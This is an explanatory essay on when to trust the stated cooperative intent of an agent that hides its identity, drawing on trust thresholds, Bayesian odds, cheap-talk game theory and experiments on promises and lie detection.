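# Trusting the stated cooperative intent of an agent that conceals its identity and origin

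## What is lost when an agent will not say who it is?

A concealed agent is a party that withholds who it is, what kind of thing it is, or where it comes from. Everyday examples include anonymous sellers, brokers for unnamed clients, and unidentified online accounts. Many of them say they want to cooperate, and the people they deal with have to decide how much to rely on that statement. Game theorists treat this decision as a trust problem with hidden information, in which one party risks a loss and the other knows things about itself that affect whether the loss will happen. Philosophers have asked when it is rational to trust such a stranger, and economists and psychologists have paid people to play small versions of the problem in the laboratory.

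Suppose an agent that conceals its identity and origin proposes a joint project to a listener and says it will do its part. This is its stated intent, which may differ from what it plans to do. If the listener declines, both get 0. If she joins and the agent behaves, she gets 10 and it gets 8. If it exploits her, she loses 30 and it gets 20. She cannot see the agent's type, meaning the private facts that determine what it wants and what it can do. Cooperative agents always behave. Exploiters win trust and then break it whenever they gain by it, as they do in a single meeting without consequences. The listener knows that 80% of the agents who make such offers are cooperative.

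If the agent will behave with probability p, joining brings the listener 10p − 30(1 − p) on average. When p is above 0.75, her trust threshold, this is more than the 0 she gets by declining. At p = 0.8 she gains 8 on average from the good cases and loses 6 from the bad ones, so joining is worth 2, a thin margin when she loses 30 one time in five. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) give the general rule that the threshold is the gap between the sure outcome and the bad one, divided by the gap between the good outcome and the bad one. Here that is 30/40. If the possible loss were 50, the threshold would be about 0.83, and at p = 0.8 the listener should decline. *Belief Diversity and Cooperation* (2025) shows that the threshold also rises with the loss in its model, even when a player does not know what the partner believes.

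People do not apply the rule as it stands. Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked students in the Boston area how likely the good outcome would have to be before they gave up a sure $10 for a gamble between $15 and $8. The rule gives about 0.29. When a lottery decided the outcome for both the student and a second person, the average answer was 0.32. When the second person decided it, the average was 0.54. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the gap to a dislike of being betrayed, apart from the money lost. A listener who minded being exploited as much as losing another 10 would need p to be above 0.8, and the offer would no longer be worth anything to her.

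Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, found nearly the opposite. Their Cornell students could keep $5 or hand it to a partner in the hope of getting $10 back, so the threshold was 0.5. They knew only the partner's four-digit code and the probability that the partner would return the $10, which was 80% for some students and 46% for others. At 80%, 70% of them handed the money over. At 46%, 54% still did, though only 29% would take a lottery at the same odds. Fetchenhauer and Dunning suggest that people dislike showing distrust to a partner they already have, whereas the Boston students were setting the terms on which they would enter a game at all. This is plausible but not settled, since the experiments also differed in what a distrusted partner received. Either way, 0.75 is the threshold the listener should use given the payoffs, but it is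 a poor forecast of what a given person will do.

New evidence changes p, and the sums are easier in odds. A share of 80% is odds of 4 to 1 that the agent is cooperative, and the threshold of 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1. The listener updates by multiplying her odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often cooperative agents than exploiters do what she has just observed. If every cooperative agent but only half of the exploiters promised to behave, the ratio would be 2 and a promise would lift her odds to 8 to 1. If every type makes the promise, the ratio is 1, and 4 to 1 stays 4 to 1. She has little room in the other direction: any behaviour with a ratio below 3/4 takes her under the threshold. (Whether concealment is behaviour of that sort depends on how many honest agents have reasons to hide.)

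The starting odds can matter more than the evidence. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) describes a test that is positive in 99% of cases where a condition is present and 2% of cases where it is absent. A positive result multiplies the odds by about 50. But if only one case in 200 has the condition, the odds after a positive result are still 1 to 4. So the listener's conclusion depends heavily on where she got her 80%.

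### What an identity supplies

Knowing an agent's identity gives a listener a reference class for her first estimate of its trustworthiness, a record of its past conduct, someone to punish if it betrays her trust, and the prospect of meeting it again.

The reference class is the group whose average the listener uses before she knows anything else. Testori, in *Who are we trusting?*, describes people as sorting others by their properties and forming expectations from the category. Suppose that half of the offers come from members of a trade association, 95% of whom are cooperative, and half from outsiders, 65% of whom are. The overall share is still 80%. If the listener can tell the groups apart, she joins only the members, which is worth 8 on average each time, so she averages 4 across all offers. If she can't, she joins everyone and averages 2. Concealment halves her average gain even though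 nobody has become less honest.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning's procedure shows how much the choice of class can matter. Of the 77 students who played the partner's role, 62% chose to give money back. The experimenters then sorted them into one group where 80% did and another where 46% did, so the same honest student could have been placed in either. Outside the laboratory, the listener may not know the rate for any group. Krueger, Grüning and Aizenberg call trust a decision under uncertainty rather than risk, because the chance that the other person will reciprocate is unknown and can only be roughly estimated.

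A track record lets the listener judge an agent by its own past conduct instead of by the average for its class, but only if the same agent is still using the name. Powers (2025) models trust in repeated games as a shortcut, in which a player stops checking a partner's actions after seeing enough cooperation. The shortcut is safe only if the player can recognise the partner. Pettit (2004), in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, argues that this condition fails for contacts met only online, because one person can use many addresses and other people can mimic that person's address. An exploiter can therefore escape its own bad record or use someone else's good one.

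Punishment can deter even agents whose character would not restrain them. In the example, an exploiter gains 12 more by exploiting than by behaving well, so a penalty of 15 would deter it if the listener caught it more than 80% of the time. If she does not know whom to look for, her chance of catching it is near zero, and raising the penalty to 1,500 would add little deterrence. *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, by Przepiorka and Diekmann, uses a used-car dealer's three-year guarantee to show how a promise can be credible. A dealer in bad cars cannot afford to give one because his customers know where to bring the car back. A seller whom nobody can find could give the same guarantee at no cost. Pettit compares the internet contact to the wearer of the ring of Gyges, which in Plato's story makes its owner invisible. Others can see that someone has arrived under a new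 address, but not that it is the person who left under the old one.

The prospect of meeting again can keep an exploiter honest without any penalty. In Przepiorka and Diekmann's model, the dealings end as soon as one side abuses trust, so a partner weighs one large gain against a stream of smaller ones. Let d be the chance of another round after each honest one. With the payoffs of the example, an agent that always behaves honestly can expect 8/(1 − d) in total, which exceeds the 20 from a single betrayal when d is above 0.6. An exploiter that expects to return with a probability of 0.7 will therefore behave honestly out of self-interest, but one that doesn't expect to return will not. This assumes that the listener would recognize the agent. If the agent can come back under a new name, it can betray the listener and still continue the dealings.

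### Hiding a name, a kind, an origin or a goal

An agent can hide some parts of its identity while showing others. In *What's in a Name?*, a study of anonymity, the sociologist Marx separates seven types of identity knowledge, including legal name, location, distinctive patterns of behaviour and social category. Four kinds of concealment seem worth distinguishing for a listener who has to decide whether to join.

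An agent that hides its name is hard to sue or to recognise next time, and its record is hard to look up. If it hides what kind of thing it is (a private person, a company, a government office, a piece of software), others have no reference class to judge it by and so can't tell what would count as a punishment, since a fine, for example, means little to an agent that owns nothing.

An agent's origin is who made it or who sent it. A lawyer may give her full name and professional registration but refuse to say who her client is. The listener then knows who the lawyer is but not whose interests she represents. Software raises the same difficulty. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, expect that machine agents will often act on behalf of particular humans, so learning that an agent is a program does not reveal whom it works for.

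Finally, an agent can disclose its name, kind and origin but withhold evidence about its goals, as a well-known firm does when it declines to show a prospective partner its plans or accounts.

A listener may have legal recourse against an agent but little basis for predicting what it will do, or the reverse. If a stranger shows her a valid passport but has never traded with anyone, she could take him to court, but she has almost nothing from which to predict his behaviour. If a trader has dealt under the same screen name for ten years, she can make predictions from his record, but she can't take him to court without knowing who he is. Cardiff University's *On Anonymity* notes that a long-standing member of an online community who keeps a stable screen name has a reputation to uphold, even though the legal name stays hidden. That reputation protects the listener as long as it is worth more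 to the trader than he could gain by exploiting her. In the example that gain is 12, so a name worth 50 to him in future business is decent security and a name worth 5 is not.

### Good goals and good incentives

The threshold is a probability of good behaviour, and an agent may behave well for different reasons. Przepiorka and Diekmann distinguish people who do not want to abuse trust, because they have internalised norms of fairness or would feel guilty, from people who lack the opportunity or would gain too little, and from people who fear for their reputation. Counting on the first reason means trusting the agent's goals, while counting on the other two means relying on its incentives.

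For a single decision, it may not matter whether an agent cooperates because of its goals or its incentives. If only half of the agents making offers had cooperative goals and incentives played no part, p would be 0.5 and the listener should decline. But if penalties or the prospect of future business led more than half of the exploiters to cooperate, p would pass 0.75 and she should join, even though the agents' goals were the same. The difference matters when the incentives lapse, for example on the last deal before the agent disappears. Concealing identity mostly weakens incentives and doesn't change the goals of a cooperative agent, which in the example cooperates whether or not anyone can find it. So the less the listener can identify the agent, the more her decision depends on its goals, which she cannot see.

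Pettit distinguishes trust from reliance differently. On his account, a person relies on others by acting on a confident belief about what they will do, as the washerwomen of Königsberg could rely on Kant to take his walk at the same hour every day. To trust them, the person must also let them see this reliance and expect that seeing it will give them a further reason to live up to it. Often that reason is esteem, because trusting people shows a good opinion of them, which they would like to keep. Pettit thinks this mechanism fails between strangers who meet only online. Each knows that the other has no grounds for a good opinion, so a show of trust looks like foolishness or a trick. He allows that one may still rationally rely on such a contact, and that an invented persona can earn trust over time, but he doubts that real people can rationally come to trust one another through online contact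 alone.

That conclusion is probably too strong as a prediction of how strangers behave. The 62% at Cornell who chose to give money back were known only by a code number and could not identify the recipient. From experiments in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland, Przepiorka and Diekmann concluded that a high proportion of participants whose incentives favoured abusing trust honoured it anyway, from non-selfish motives. But people in an experiment know that they are dealing with other participants, so they can still judge a stranger by how such people usually behave. A listener cannot do this with an agent that will not say what kind of thing it is, so the laboratory figures should not reassure her much.

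### Equilibrium, separating and pooling

How much a listener can learn from an agent's conduct depends on what other types of agent would do in its place. In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party would gain by changing only its own, together with beliefs that fit what each type actually does. In a separating equilibrium, the types act differently, so the listener can tell them apart. The car guarantee is an example if dealers in good cars offer it, dealers in bad cars do not, and buyers buy only cars that come with one. In a pooling equilibrium, all types act alike, so the agent's conduct gives the listener no reason to change her initial estimate of its type.

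Przepiorka and Diekmann describe an earlier experiment by Bolle and Kaehler in which partners could send a gift before the other player chose whether to trust them. The gift cost too much for a dishonest partner to come out ahead. When the share of honest partners is below a threshold, theory favours an outcome in which only they pay for the gift, because nobody would trust them without it. When the share is above the threshold, honest partners can expect trust anyway, so nobody sends a gift. The results came fairly close to these predictions but did not match them perfectly.

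In the example, 80% of agents are cooperative, which is above the 75% threshold, so the outcome is pooling. Every agent says it will behave, and the listener joins them all. She gains 2 on average, and the exploiters collect 20 each. No exploiter would do better by admitting its plans, because she would then decline. Words alone could not separate the types either, because if she joined only agents who promised to behave, exploiters would promise too. If the cooperative share fell below 75%, she would decline everyone, and each cooperative agent would lose the 8 it would have earned honestly.

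## When is a bare statement of cooperative intent worth believing?

Exploiters promise to cooperate because they lose nothing by promising and may get the listener to join. Game theorists call such a promise cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses the term for messages that have no direct downside for the sender, bind no one and cannot be verified. An unsigned message that reads "I will do my part" is cheap talk. A signed contract is not, because it binds the signer, and neither is a bank statement, because the reader can check it.

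Farrell and Rabin argue that a bare statement of intent can be informative even though the words themselves change nobody's payoff. The listener acts on the words, and her action changes both her payoff and the speaker's. If a misled listener would do something that also hurts the speaker, then even a speaker who lies whenever lying helps them has a reason to tell the truth.

### Talk about what one is

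In their first two examples, a company, Rayco, must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding or an undemanding job. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but Rayco thinks the two are equally likely. Rayco wants to give her the demanding job if her ability is high and the undemanding job if it is low, because an able person would get bored in the undemanding job and perform badly. The two examples differ only in what Sally wants.

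| Sally's ability | Job | Rayco gets | Sally gets if she wants the job that suits her | Sally gets if she always wants the demanding job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Demanding | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| High | Undemanding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | Demanding | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Low | Undemanding | 3 | 1 | 1 |

If Rayco learns nothing about Sally's ability, it should give her the undemanding job, which brings it 1.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one. When Sally wants the job that suits her, she can tell Rayco how able she is, and Rayco can believe her without a diploma or other costly proof, because lying would get her a job worth 0 to her. Believing her raises Rayco's average from 1.5 to 2 and Sally's from 0.5 to 1.5.

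In the other version, Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better and Rayco finds performance hard to monitor. A low-ability Sally gets 2 by claiming high ability and 1 by admitting the truth. If Rayco believed the claim, everyone would make it, and Rayco would average 0.5. Rayco therefore ignores the claim and gives her the undemanding job, so a high-ability Sally gets 0 even though she told the truth. The two versions differ only in what a low-ability Sally wants Rayco to believe.

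Talk can also fail when nobody has a reason to lie. If Rayco ignores whatever Sally says, she might as well make random noises, and if her noises are random, Rayco is right to ignore them. This is called a babbling equilibrium, and every game with cheap talk has one. Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd in the version where Sally wants the job that suits her. They argue that people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. That seems right when both people know the other is a person. It is less safe to assume with an agent that hides what it is, because the listener has to guess whether "doing my part" means the same thing to both of them. More talk can still clear up a misunderstanding, though it can't remove a motive to lie.

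When the interests of speaker and listener partly conflict, talk can convey some information, but only vaguely. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed this case for a speaker who privately knows a single number. Suppose that Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and that she would like Rayco to guess 10 points too high. If Rayco took exact figures at face value, she would add 10 to hers, and if Rayco subtracted 10, she would add 20, so Rayco cannot rely on exact figures. But she can credibly say whether she is above or below 30, in which case Rayco's best guess is 65 or 15. If her ability were 25, for example, she would tell the truth, because she would want Rayco to guess 35, and 15 is closer to that than 65 is.

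In the standard version of the model, a bias of 10 points rules out any finer division than this one, and a bias of 25 points rules out this one too. Crawford and Sobel proved that when talk is informative in their model, the speaker always reveals only the interval that contains the number. They also showed that, under further assumptions, the listener does better when the two sides' preferences are closer, provided both sides settle on the most informative equilibrium.

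### Talk about what one will do

A concealed agent that offers to cooperate is usually talking about its plans. Unlike its abilities, which are settled before it speaks, its plans may depend on whether it expects the listener to believe it.

Farrell and Rabin describe two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to have dinner together and have several restaurants to choose from. Susan says she is going to Eatery 2. If Roberto believes her, he will go there, and then she will want to go there too. This makes her statement self-committing, meaning that the speaker would want to carry it out if the listener believed it. If she were going somewhere else, she would not want him to believe it, so the statement is also self-signalling, meaning that the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it is true.

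Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, define both conditions precisely. Here u(a, r) is the speaker's payoff from doing a when the listener responds with r, and R(a) is the listener's best response to a. An act a is self-committing if u(a, R(a)) > u(b, R(a)) for every other act b. The game is self-signalling if u(a, R(a)) > u(a, r) for every act a and every response r other than R(a). Self-commitment means that if the listener believes the statement, the speaker does best by acting as stated. Self-signalling means that whichever act the speaker chooses, even one that breaks the promise, the speaker prefers the listener's best response to that act over any other response.

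In a prisoner's dilemma, a speaker who promises to cooperate would break her promise if her partner believed it, and she wants him to believe it even if she plans to break it. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two partners choose how hard to work on a joint enterprise. If the other partner works hard, the speaker gets 7 by working hard and 8 by shirking. If she shirks, his hard work raises her payoff from 6 to 8.

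Game theorists disagree about statements that are self-committing but not self-signalling. The usual example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose to hunt stag or rabbits. They get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 8. Suppose Artemis says she will hunt stag. If Calliope believes her, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so the statement is self-committing. But if Artemis has already decided to hunt rabbits, she gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag and only 7 if Calliope also hunts rabbits. Artemis therefore wants to be believed whichever she plans to hunt, so the statement is not self-signalling.

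Joseph Farrell argued in 1988 that self-commitment is enough for credibility. Robert Aumann objected in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that Artemis would say the same thing whatever she planned, so an agreement to play the better outcome "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, 2000). Calliope has reason to be careful, since hunting stag is her better choice only if she is more than 7/8 sure that Artemis will hunt stag too.

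Farrell conceded the point for a speaker who chooses her move before her message, but thought it unclear for one who chooses her message first. His view has some merit. A speaker who has not yet decided on her move may reason that the listener will probably believe her and that keeping her word is then her best choice, so making the statement can lead her to act on it.

Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, found a sense in which Aumann was right. Lo assumed that the two sides share a language, so that a listener who responds to messages at all responds to their ordinary meaning. Lo then repeatedly discarded strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. In games that meet both conditions, only the speaker's favourite coordinated outcome survives. In Lo's investment game, where the speaker always wants the listener to invest, every speaker says "invest"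 whatever she plans to do, and every outcome survives, including the good one. A statement that is not self-signalling therefore can't guarantee coordination, but people may still coordinate after it.

### The speaker who will never invest

Baliga and Morris moved the dispute to a setting closer to that of a concealed agent, in which the listener doesn't know the speaker's type. Two firms decide at the same time whether to invest. A firm that invests gets back 100 if the other also invests and nothing if it doesn't. Each firm also receives an amount x whenever the other invests, whether or not it invests itself. Both firms know that investing costs the listener 90. It costs the speaker 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and only the speaker knows which. A speaker with a cost of 110 never invests, because investing returns at most 100.

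Without talk, nobody invests. Even if every low-cost speaker invested, a listener who invested would gain 10 four times in five and lose 90 one time in five, an average of 4/5 × 10 − 1/5 × 90 = −10. (The amount x drops out because her choice does not affect whether she receives it.) To invest, she would have to be more than 90% sure that the speaker is low-cost, and she is only 80% sure. The low-cost speakers, who would have been good partners, lose the deal because of the others.

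Now suppose the speaker announces its cost. In the first case, x = −1, so each firm's investment slightly harms the other. Telling the truth is then an equilibrium. A low-cost speaker that tells the truth gets 10 − 1 = 9, because both firms invest, and it would get 0 by claiming a high cost. A high-cost speaker won't invest whatever it says. If it claimed a low cost, the listener would invest and the speaker would lose 1, so it tells the truth.

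With x = +1, joint investment is worth even more, 11 to each firm, but no equilibrium includes any investment. A high-cost speaker now gets 1 if the listener invests and 0 if she does not, so it also claims a low cost. The claim therefore no longer distinguishes the types, and the listener again faces a payoff of −10 from investing.

Baliga and Morris note that only the high-cost speaker's x matters here. If the high-cost speaker lost 1 while everyone else gained 1, honest talk would work again. So a listener needs to ask what a dishonest speaker would gain from her belief, because she learns little from asking what an honest one would gain. Even a very small gain can be enough to motivate a lie. In the example, the high-cost speaker would expose her to a loss of 90 to gain 1.

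They also prove, more generally, that talk does not affect the listener's behaviour in any equilibrium if she has only two possible actions and every type of speaker, whatever it intends to do itself, prefers that she take the same one. If one message made her more likely to take the preferred action than another did, any type sending the less effective message would do better by switching messages, without changing what it planned to do. So nobody would send the less effective message, and all the messages that speakers do send must get the same response.

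The result has exceptions. Baliga and Morris construct a case in which the listener has three possible actions and every type of speaker ranks them in the same order, yet talk still conveys information, though they call such communication very fragile. Talk can also convey information when both parties speak. Neither exception applies when the listener can only join or decline and only one agent speaks.

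### What people do with such statements

Charness tested Aumann's objection on a total of 252 students in Barcelona across all versions of the experiment. They played ten rounds, with new random pairings each round, and never learned who their partners were. In the stag hunt sessions, both players got 90 points if both chose B and 70 if both chose A. If they chose differently, the one who chose A got 80 and the one who chose B got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version. One player in each pair filled in a form that began "I intend to play". The other read it, and then both chose.

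Senders announced B in 95% of rounds, and played it 94% of the time after announcing it. Both players chose B in 86% of rounds, compared with 16% in sessions without messages. In every group, listeners did best by believing the sender. This is clear evidence against the view that listeners will ignore a message simply because the sender wants them to believe it.

Charness then reversed the order, so that senders chose their act before writing their message, and listeners knew this. Senders still announced B in 82% of rounds, but only 57% of those who announced B had chosen it. In the version they played, B was worthwhile for a listener only if the chance that the sender had chosen it was at least about 86%. Both players chose B in 38% of rounds, but results varied widely among the six groups. Two played B almost throughout, two soon settled on A, and two were still mixed after ten rounds.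 With so few groups, the most cautious statistical test found no significant difference between these results and those without messages.

Standard theory gives no obvious reason for the order of message and act to matter, because the listener cannot see the act in either case. The results fit Farrell's intuition better. Someone who has already chosen A can use the message only to mislead, and listeners seem to notice this. Schlag and Vida's *Believing when credible* later developed a theory of talk about intentions and past actions in which credibility also depends on timing.

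The results of an experiment in Manchester were much closer to Aumann's view. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), both players announced their intentions simultaneously by computer. In a stag hunt, pairs reached the best outcome 18.5% of the time with messages and 5.5% without. Players who announced the risky act carried it out only 45% of the time. In a similar game, a player who took the safe act got the same payoff whatever the partner did, and so had no motive to mislead. Players who announced the risky act in that game carried it out 87% of the time, and 70% of pairs reached the best outcome.

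The payoffs alone do not explain the difference between the cities. When Charness used the Manchester stag hunt in Barcelona, with a written message from one side only, pairs reached the best outcome 84% of the time. The results may have differed because both sides spoke at once in Manchester, because they used computers, or because the students expected different things of each other, but Charness draws no firm conclusion. Honesty varied a great deal even between groups of students, so these experiments do not give a listener a general rate of honesty.

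The Barcelona counts do show how a motive to mislead affects a message's value. The table compares three games in which senders gave their message before acting. Its last column gives the likelihood ratio, which is the share of senders who had announced cooperation among those who later cooperated, divided by the same share among those who did not cooperate.

| Game | What a sender who does not cooperate gains if the listener does | Senders who did not cooperate but had announced that they would | Likelihood ratio |
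|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game with a safe act | Nothing | 3 of 23 (13%) | 7.7 |
| Stag hunt | 10 points | 19 of 30 (63%) | 1.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 50 points | 64 of 81 (79%) | 1.0 |

These are small numbers, and only nine senders cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so its ratio is rough. But the order fits Aumann's argument. The message was strong evidence of cooperation when senders had nothing to gain from a false belief, but when they had a lot to gain, those who cooperated and those who didn't sent it about equally often.

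Talk in the stag hunt mostly worked by changing what people did, an effect that a likelihood ratio does not capture. When Charness ran the Manchester payoffs, all 120 messages announced cooperation, so they could not distinguish one sender from another. Yet 89% of the senders cooperated, whereas players in Manchester without messages had cooperated only 19% of the time. These figures come from different cities, but the message-free sessions in Barcelona support the same conclusion. Talk had this effect because each sender expected the listener to believe the message, which made cooperation the sender's own best choice.

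### "I will do my part"

Whether a concealed agent's promise could work in the same way depends on what the agent would do if the listener believed it. The promise is self-committing if the agent is cooperative, because it would then behave, but not if the agent is an exploiter, which would get 20 by exploiting her and 8 by behaving. The listener cannot apply this test without knowing the agent's type, which is what she is trying to find out.

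She can apply Aumann's stricter test, because it concerns only what an agent would want if its promise were false. An agent that intends to exploit her gets 20 if she joins and 0 if she declines. It wants her to believe the promise, so the promise is not self-signalling. Baliga and Morris's general result also applies, because she can only join or decline, and every agent prefers that she join, whether it expects to earn 8 or 20. A longer or warmer promise is no more credible, since an exploiter can copy any text a cooperative agent writes.

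The promise therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1. The listener should still join, but only because her odds of 4 to 1 were already good enough before the agent spoke. The promise would be informative only if an exploiter were worse off when she joins than when she declines, as the high-cost firm is when x = −1.

Farrell's defence of cheap talk does not make the promise credible, because it covers speakers who do best by keeping their word once they expect the listener to believe it, as in the stag hunt. It may also apply to parties who hold back only because they fear each other. An exploiter that expects to be believed does best by breaking its word, like the senders in the prisoner's dilemma, most of whom announced cooperation and then did not cooperate.

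This assumes that exploiters lie whenever lying benefits them, but Farrell and Rabin remark that real people seem to lie less than game theory implies. If one exploiter in five refused to make a false promise, the ratio would be 1.25 and the listener's odds would rise to 5 to 1. Experiments with people could show how much a stranger's promise should raise the odds, but the results would be of limited use to a listener who doesn't know whether she is dealing with a person.

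She can still believe some of the other things the agent tells her. Once she has decided to join, cooperative agents and exploiters both want her to turn up at the right place, so she can believe either kind about where and when to meet. But she may then mistake the agent's accuracy about the meeting for a sign of good intentions. Exploiters have as much reason as cooperative agents to get these details right, so the accuracy also has a likelihood ratio of 1.

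## How well do people judge a stranger's promise?

The case against believing a bare promise depends on the assumption that people lie whenever it benefits them. Economists have tested this assumption by letting strangers make promises that nobody can enforce and counting how many they keep. Psychologists have instead tested listeners by asking them to pick out liars or predict what a new acquaintance will do.

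### Promises that nobody can enforce

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, gave pairs of students in Santa Barbara a problem much like the listener's. An investor decided whether to join a partner. If she stayed out, both got $5. If she joined, the partner could take $14 and leave her with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die for her. The die paid her $12 unless it came up 1. A roll was worth $10 to her on average, so her trust threshold was 0.5. An investor who ended up with nothing could not tell whether the partner had kept the money or the die had come up 1. Each pair played only once, so a partner who cared only about money would never roll, whatever he had promised.

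In some sessions, partners could first write whatever they liked to the investor on a sheet of paper. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version in which staying out paid both players $7, which raised the investor's threshold to 0.7.

| What each player gets if the investor stays out | Could the partner write first? | Investors who joined | Partners who rolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | No | 56% | 44% |
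| $5 | Yes | 74% | 67% |
| $7 | No | 23% | 25% |
| $7 | Yes | 47% | 49% |

Even without messages, many partners chose to give up $4 for a stranger. Messages from the partner to the investor raised the share who did so by more than 20 percentage points in both versions. Messages from the investor to the partner had no significant effect, so friendly contact alone does not seem to explain the increase.

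Charness and Dufwenberg then separated the partners who had stated an intention to roll from those who had written something else or nothing. Across both versions, 79% of those who promised went on to roll, compared with 33% of the rest. Investors did well to believe the promises, since joining after one was worth $7.50 on average in the $5 version and about $8.30 in the $7 version. Joining without a promise in the $7 version was worth only $1.60, because just 16% of those partners rolled.

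In the same data, 38 of the 52 partners who rolled had promised (73%), compared with 10 of the 39 who did not roll (26%). This gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.9, which would raise the listener's odds from 4 to 1 to more than 11 to 1. The figure is rough, since the ratio was 1.5 in the $5 version and 5.2 in the $7 version. But theory predicts a ratio of 1 here, because every partner gained when the investor joined.

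The students whom Charness studied in Barcelona, who played a prisoner's dilemma, were much readier to lie than the Santa Barbara students, perhaps partly because of the form of the message. The Barcelona students had to complete a sentence about their intended move, so those who planned to defect had to lie or reveal their plan. The Santa Barbara students had a blank sheet, so a partner who meant to keep the $14 but disliked lying could write something pleasant without promising anything. One student filled the sheet with a poem and made-up advice from famous people.

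The promises in Santa Barbara were good evidence because most of the partners who kept the money had not made a false promise, even though there was no penalty for lying. An exploiter with no scruples about lying would promise every time, so its promise would not be evidence that it will cooperate.

### Why people keep their word, and to whom

Charness and Dufwenberg explain the results by guilt, which in their account a person feels when he believes he has given someone less than she expected. Suppose the partner thinks the investor expects him to roll with probability τ. If he keeps the money, he believes he has let her down by 10τ dollars, and guilt makes keeping it worth 10γτ dollars less to him, where γ is his sensitivity to guilt. He rolls if 14 − 10γτ is less than 10. If γ is 0.6 and τ is 0.5, keeping the money is worth $11 to him and he keeps it. If τ is 0.7 instead, keeping the money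 is worth $9.80 and he rolls. A promise can therefore change what he does by changing what he thinks she expects.

The partners' own guesses about what investors expected of them fit this account. In every version of the experiment, those who rolled guessed higher than those who kept the money. But people who already plan to roll may assume that others can predict it, in which case the plan causes the guess rather than resulting from it.

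In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) switched partners after the promise to test whether people keep their word only to avoid disappointing the recipient. He had 192 students in Jena chat in pairs at screened-off computers, each sending two short messages. The computer then picked one student in each pair to choose between the same two options, now in euros. In half of the pairs, it also replaced the recipient with someone from another pair. The student choosing knew about the switch and could read what the new recipient's earlier partner had written to her. The recipient did not know whether she had been switched, so a promise raised her hopes equally either way. If people keep promises only to avoid disappointing such hopes, the switch should make no difference.

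Switching partners made a large difference to whether students kept their promises. Students who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time when they stayed with the partner they had promised. After a switch, they rolled 54% of the time if the new partner had received the same promise from another student, and 52% of the time if the new partner had received no promise. Yet students thought that a new partner who had received a promise from someone else expected about as much from them as their original partner did, so guilt over disappointing expectations can't explain the gap between 73% and 54%. Vanberg concludes that people care about keeping their own word to the person they gave it to.

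This is a problem for someone dealing with a concealed agent, because she often can't tell whether whoever wrote the promise will also act on it. A negotiator may make the promise while a manager she never hears from decides whether to deliver. An account may pass to someone else between the message and the deal. In such cases Vanberg's switched pairs are the closer comparison, where a promise from someone else added about two percentage points to the rate of good behaviour, a difference well within chance.

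*Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* concludes that cooperators are more likely to send promises, and that promising does not make anyone more trustworthy. In its trust game, people who promised were more trustworthy than those who did not, even when their messages never reached the other player. But when the experimenters allowed only messages without promises, average cooperation did not fall. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the result of Vanberg's experiment, in which chance alone decided whether promisers faced the person they had promised.

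This dispute matters little to a listener who receives a promise without asking for it, since people who promised behaved better in all three experiments. It matters if she is deciding whether to ask for one. If promises bind people, asking may turn some would-be exploiters into honest partners. But if promises only mark people who would have cooperated anyway, asking makes a promise weaker evidence, because exploiters who would have kept quiet now have to answer.

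The players in these experiments saw only each other's written messages, as they might with a concealed agent, but they knew that a fellow student had written them.

### Can listeners spot a lie?

In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled the results of experiments in which 24,483 people judged, without training or equipment, whether others were lying. The judges were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They leaned towards belief, accepting 61% of true statements and catching 47% of lies.

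The listener should therefore give her own impression little weight. Suppose she is as good as the average judge, who accepts 61% of truths and 53% of lies. If the promise sounds sincere to her, the ratio is 61/53, or 1.15, and her odds rise from 4 to 1 to 4.6 to 1. If it sounds false, the ratio is 39/47, or 0.83, and her odds fall to 3.3 to 1. Both results are above her threshold of 3 to 1, so she should join either way.

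People lose little accuracy in judging whether a stranger is lying when they can't see the stranger's face. Judges who saw silent video were right 50.5% of the time, those who only heard the speaker 53%, and those who had both sound and picture 54%. In experiments that compared media directly, judges did better with written transcripts than with silent video, and about as well as with sound, with or without a picture. The few useful cues therefore seem to be mostly in the words. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people imagine liars as tormented and anxious, and look for those signs when they watch video, even though honest people show them too.

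Those transcripts recorded speech, however, while an agent that writes can prepare its messages. In experiments that varied preparation, prepared lies were slightly harder to tell from the truth, and prepared messages, whether true or false, seemed more truthful. Judges who had already seen or heard a speaker were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those who had not. When a concealed agent appears for the first time, the listener has nothing to compare its promise with.

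Experience does not seem to make people better at detecting lies. When police officers, judges, auditors and others whose work exposes them to lies judged the same statements as other people, they were no more accurate. Across all the studies they were more suspicious, but Bond and DePaulo found almost no advantage in accuracy after adjusting for differences between the studies. Some individual experiments reported success rates of around 70%, which Bond and DePaulo attributed to random variation.

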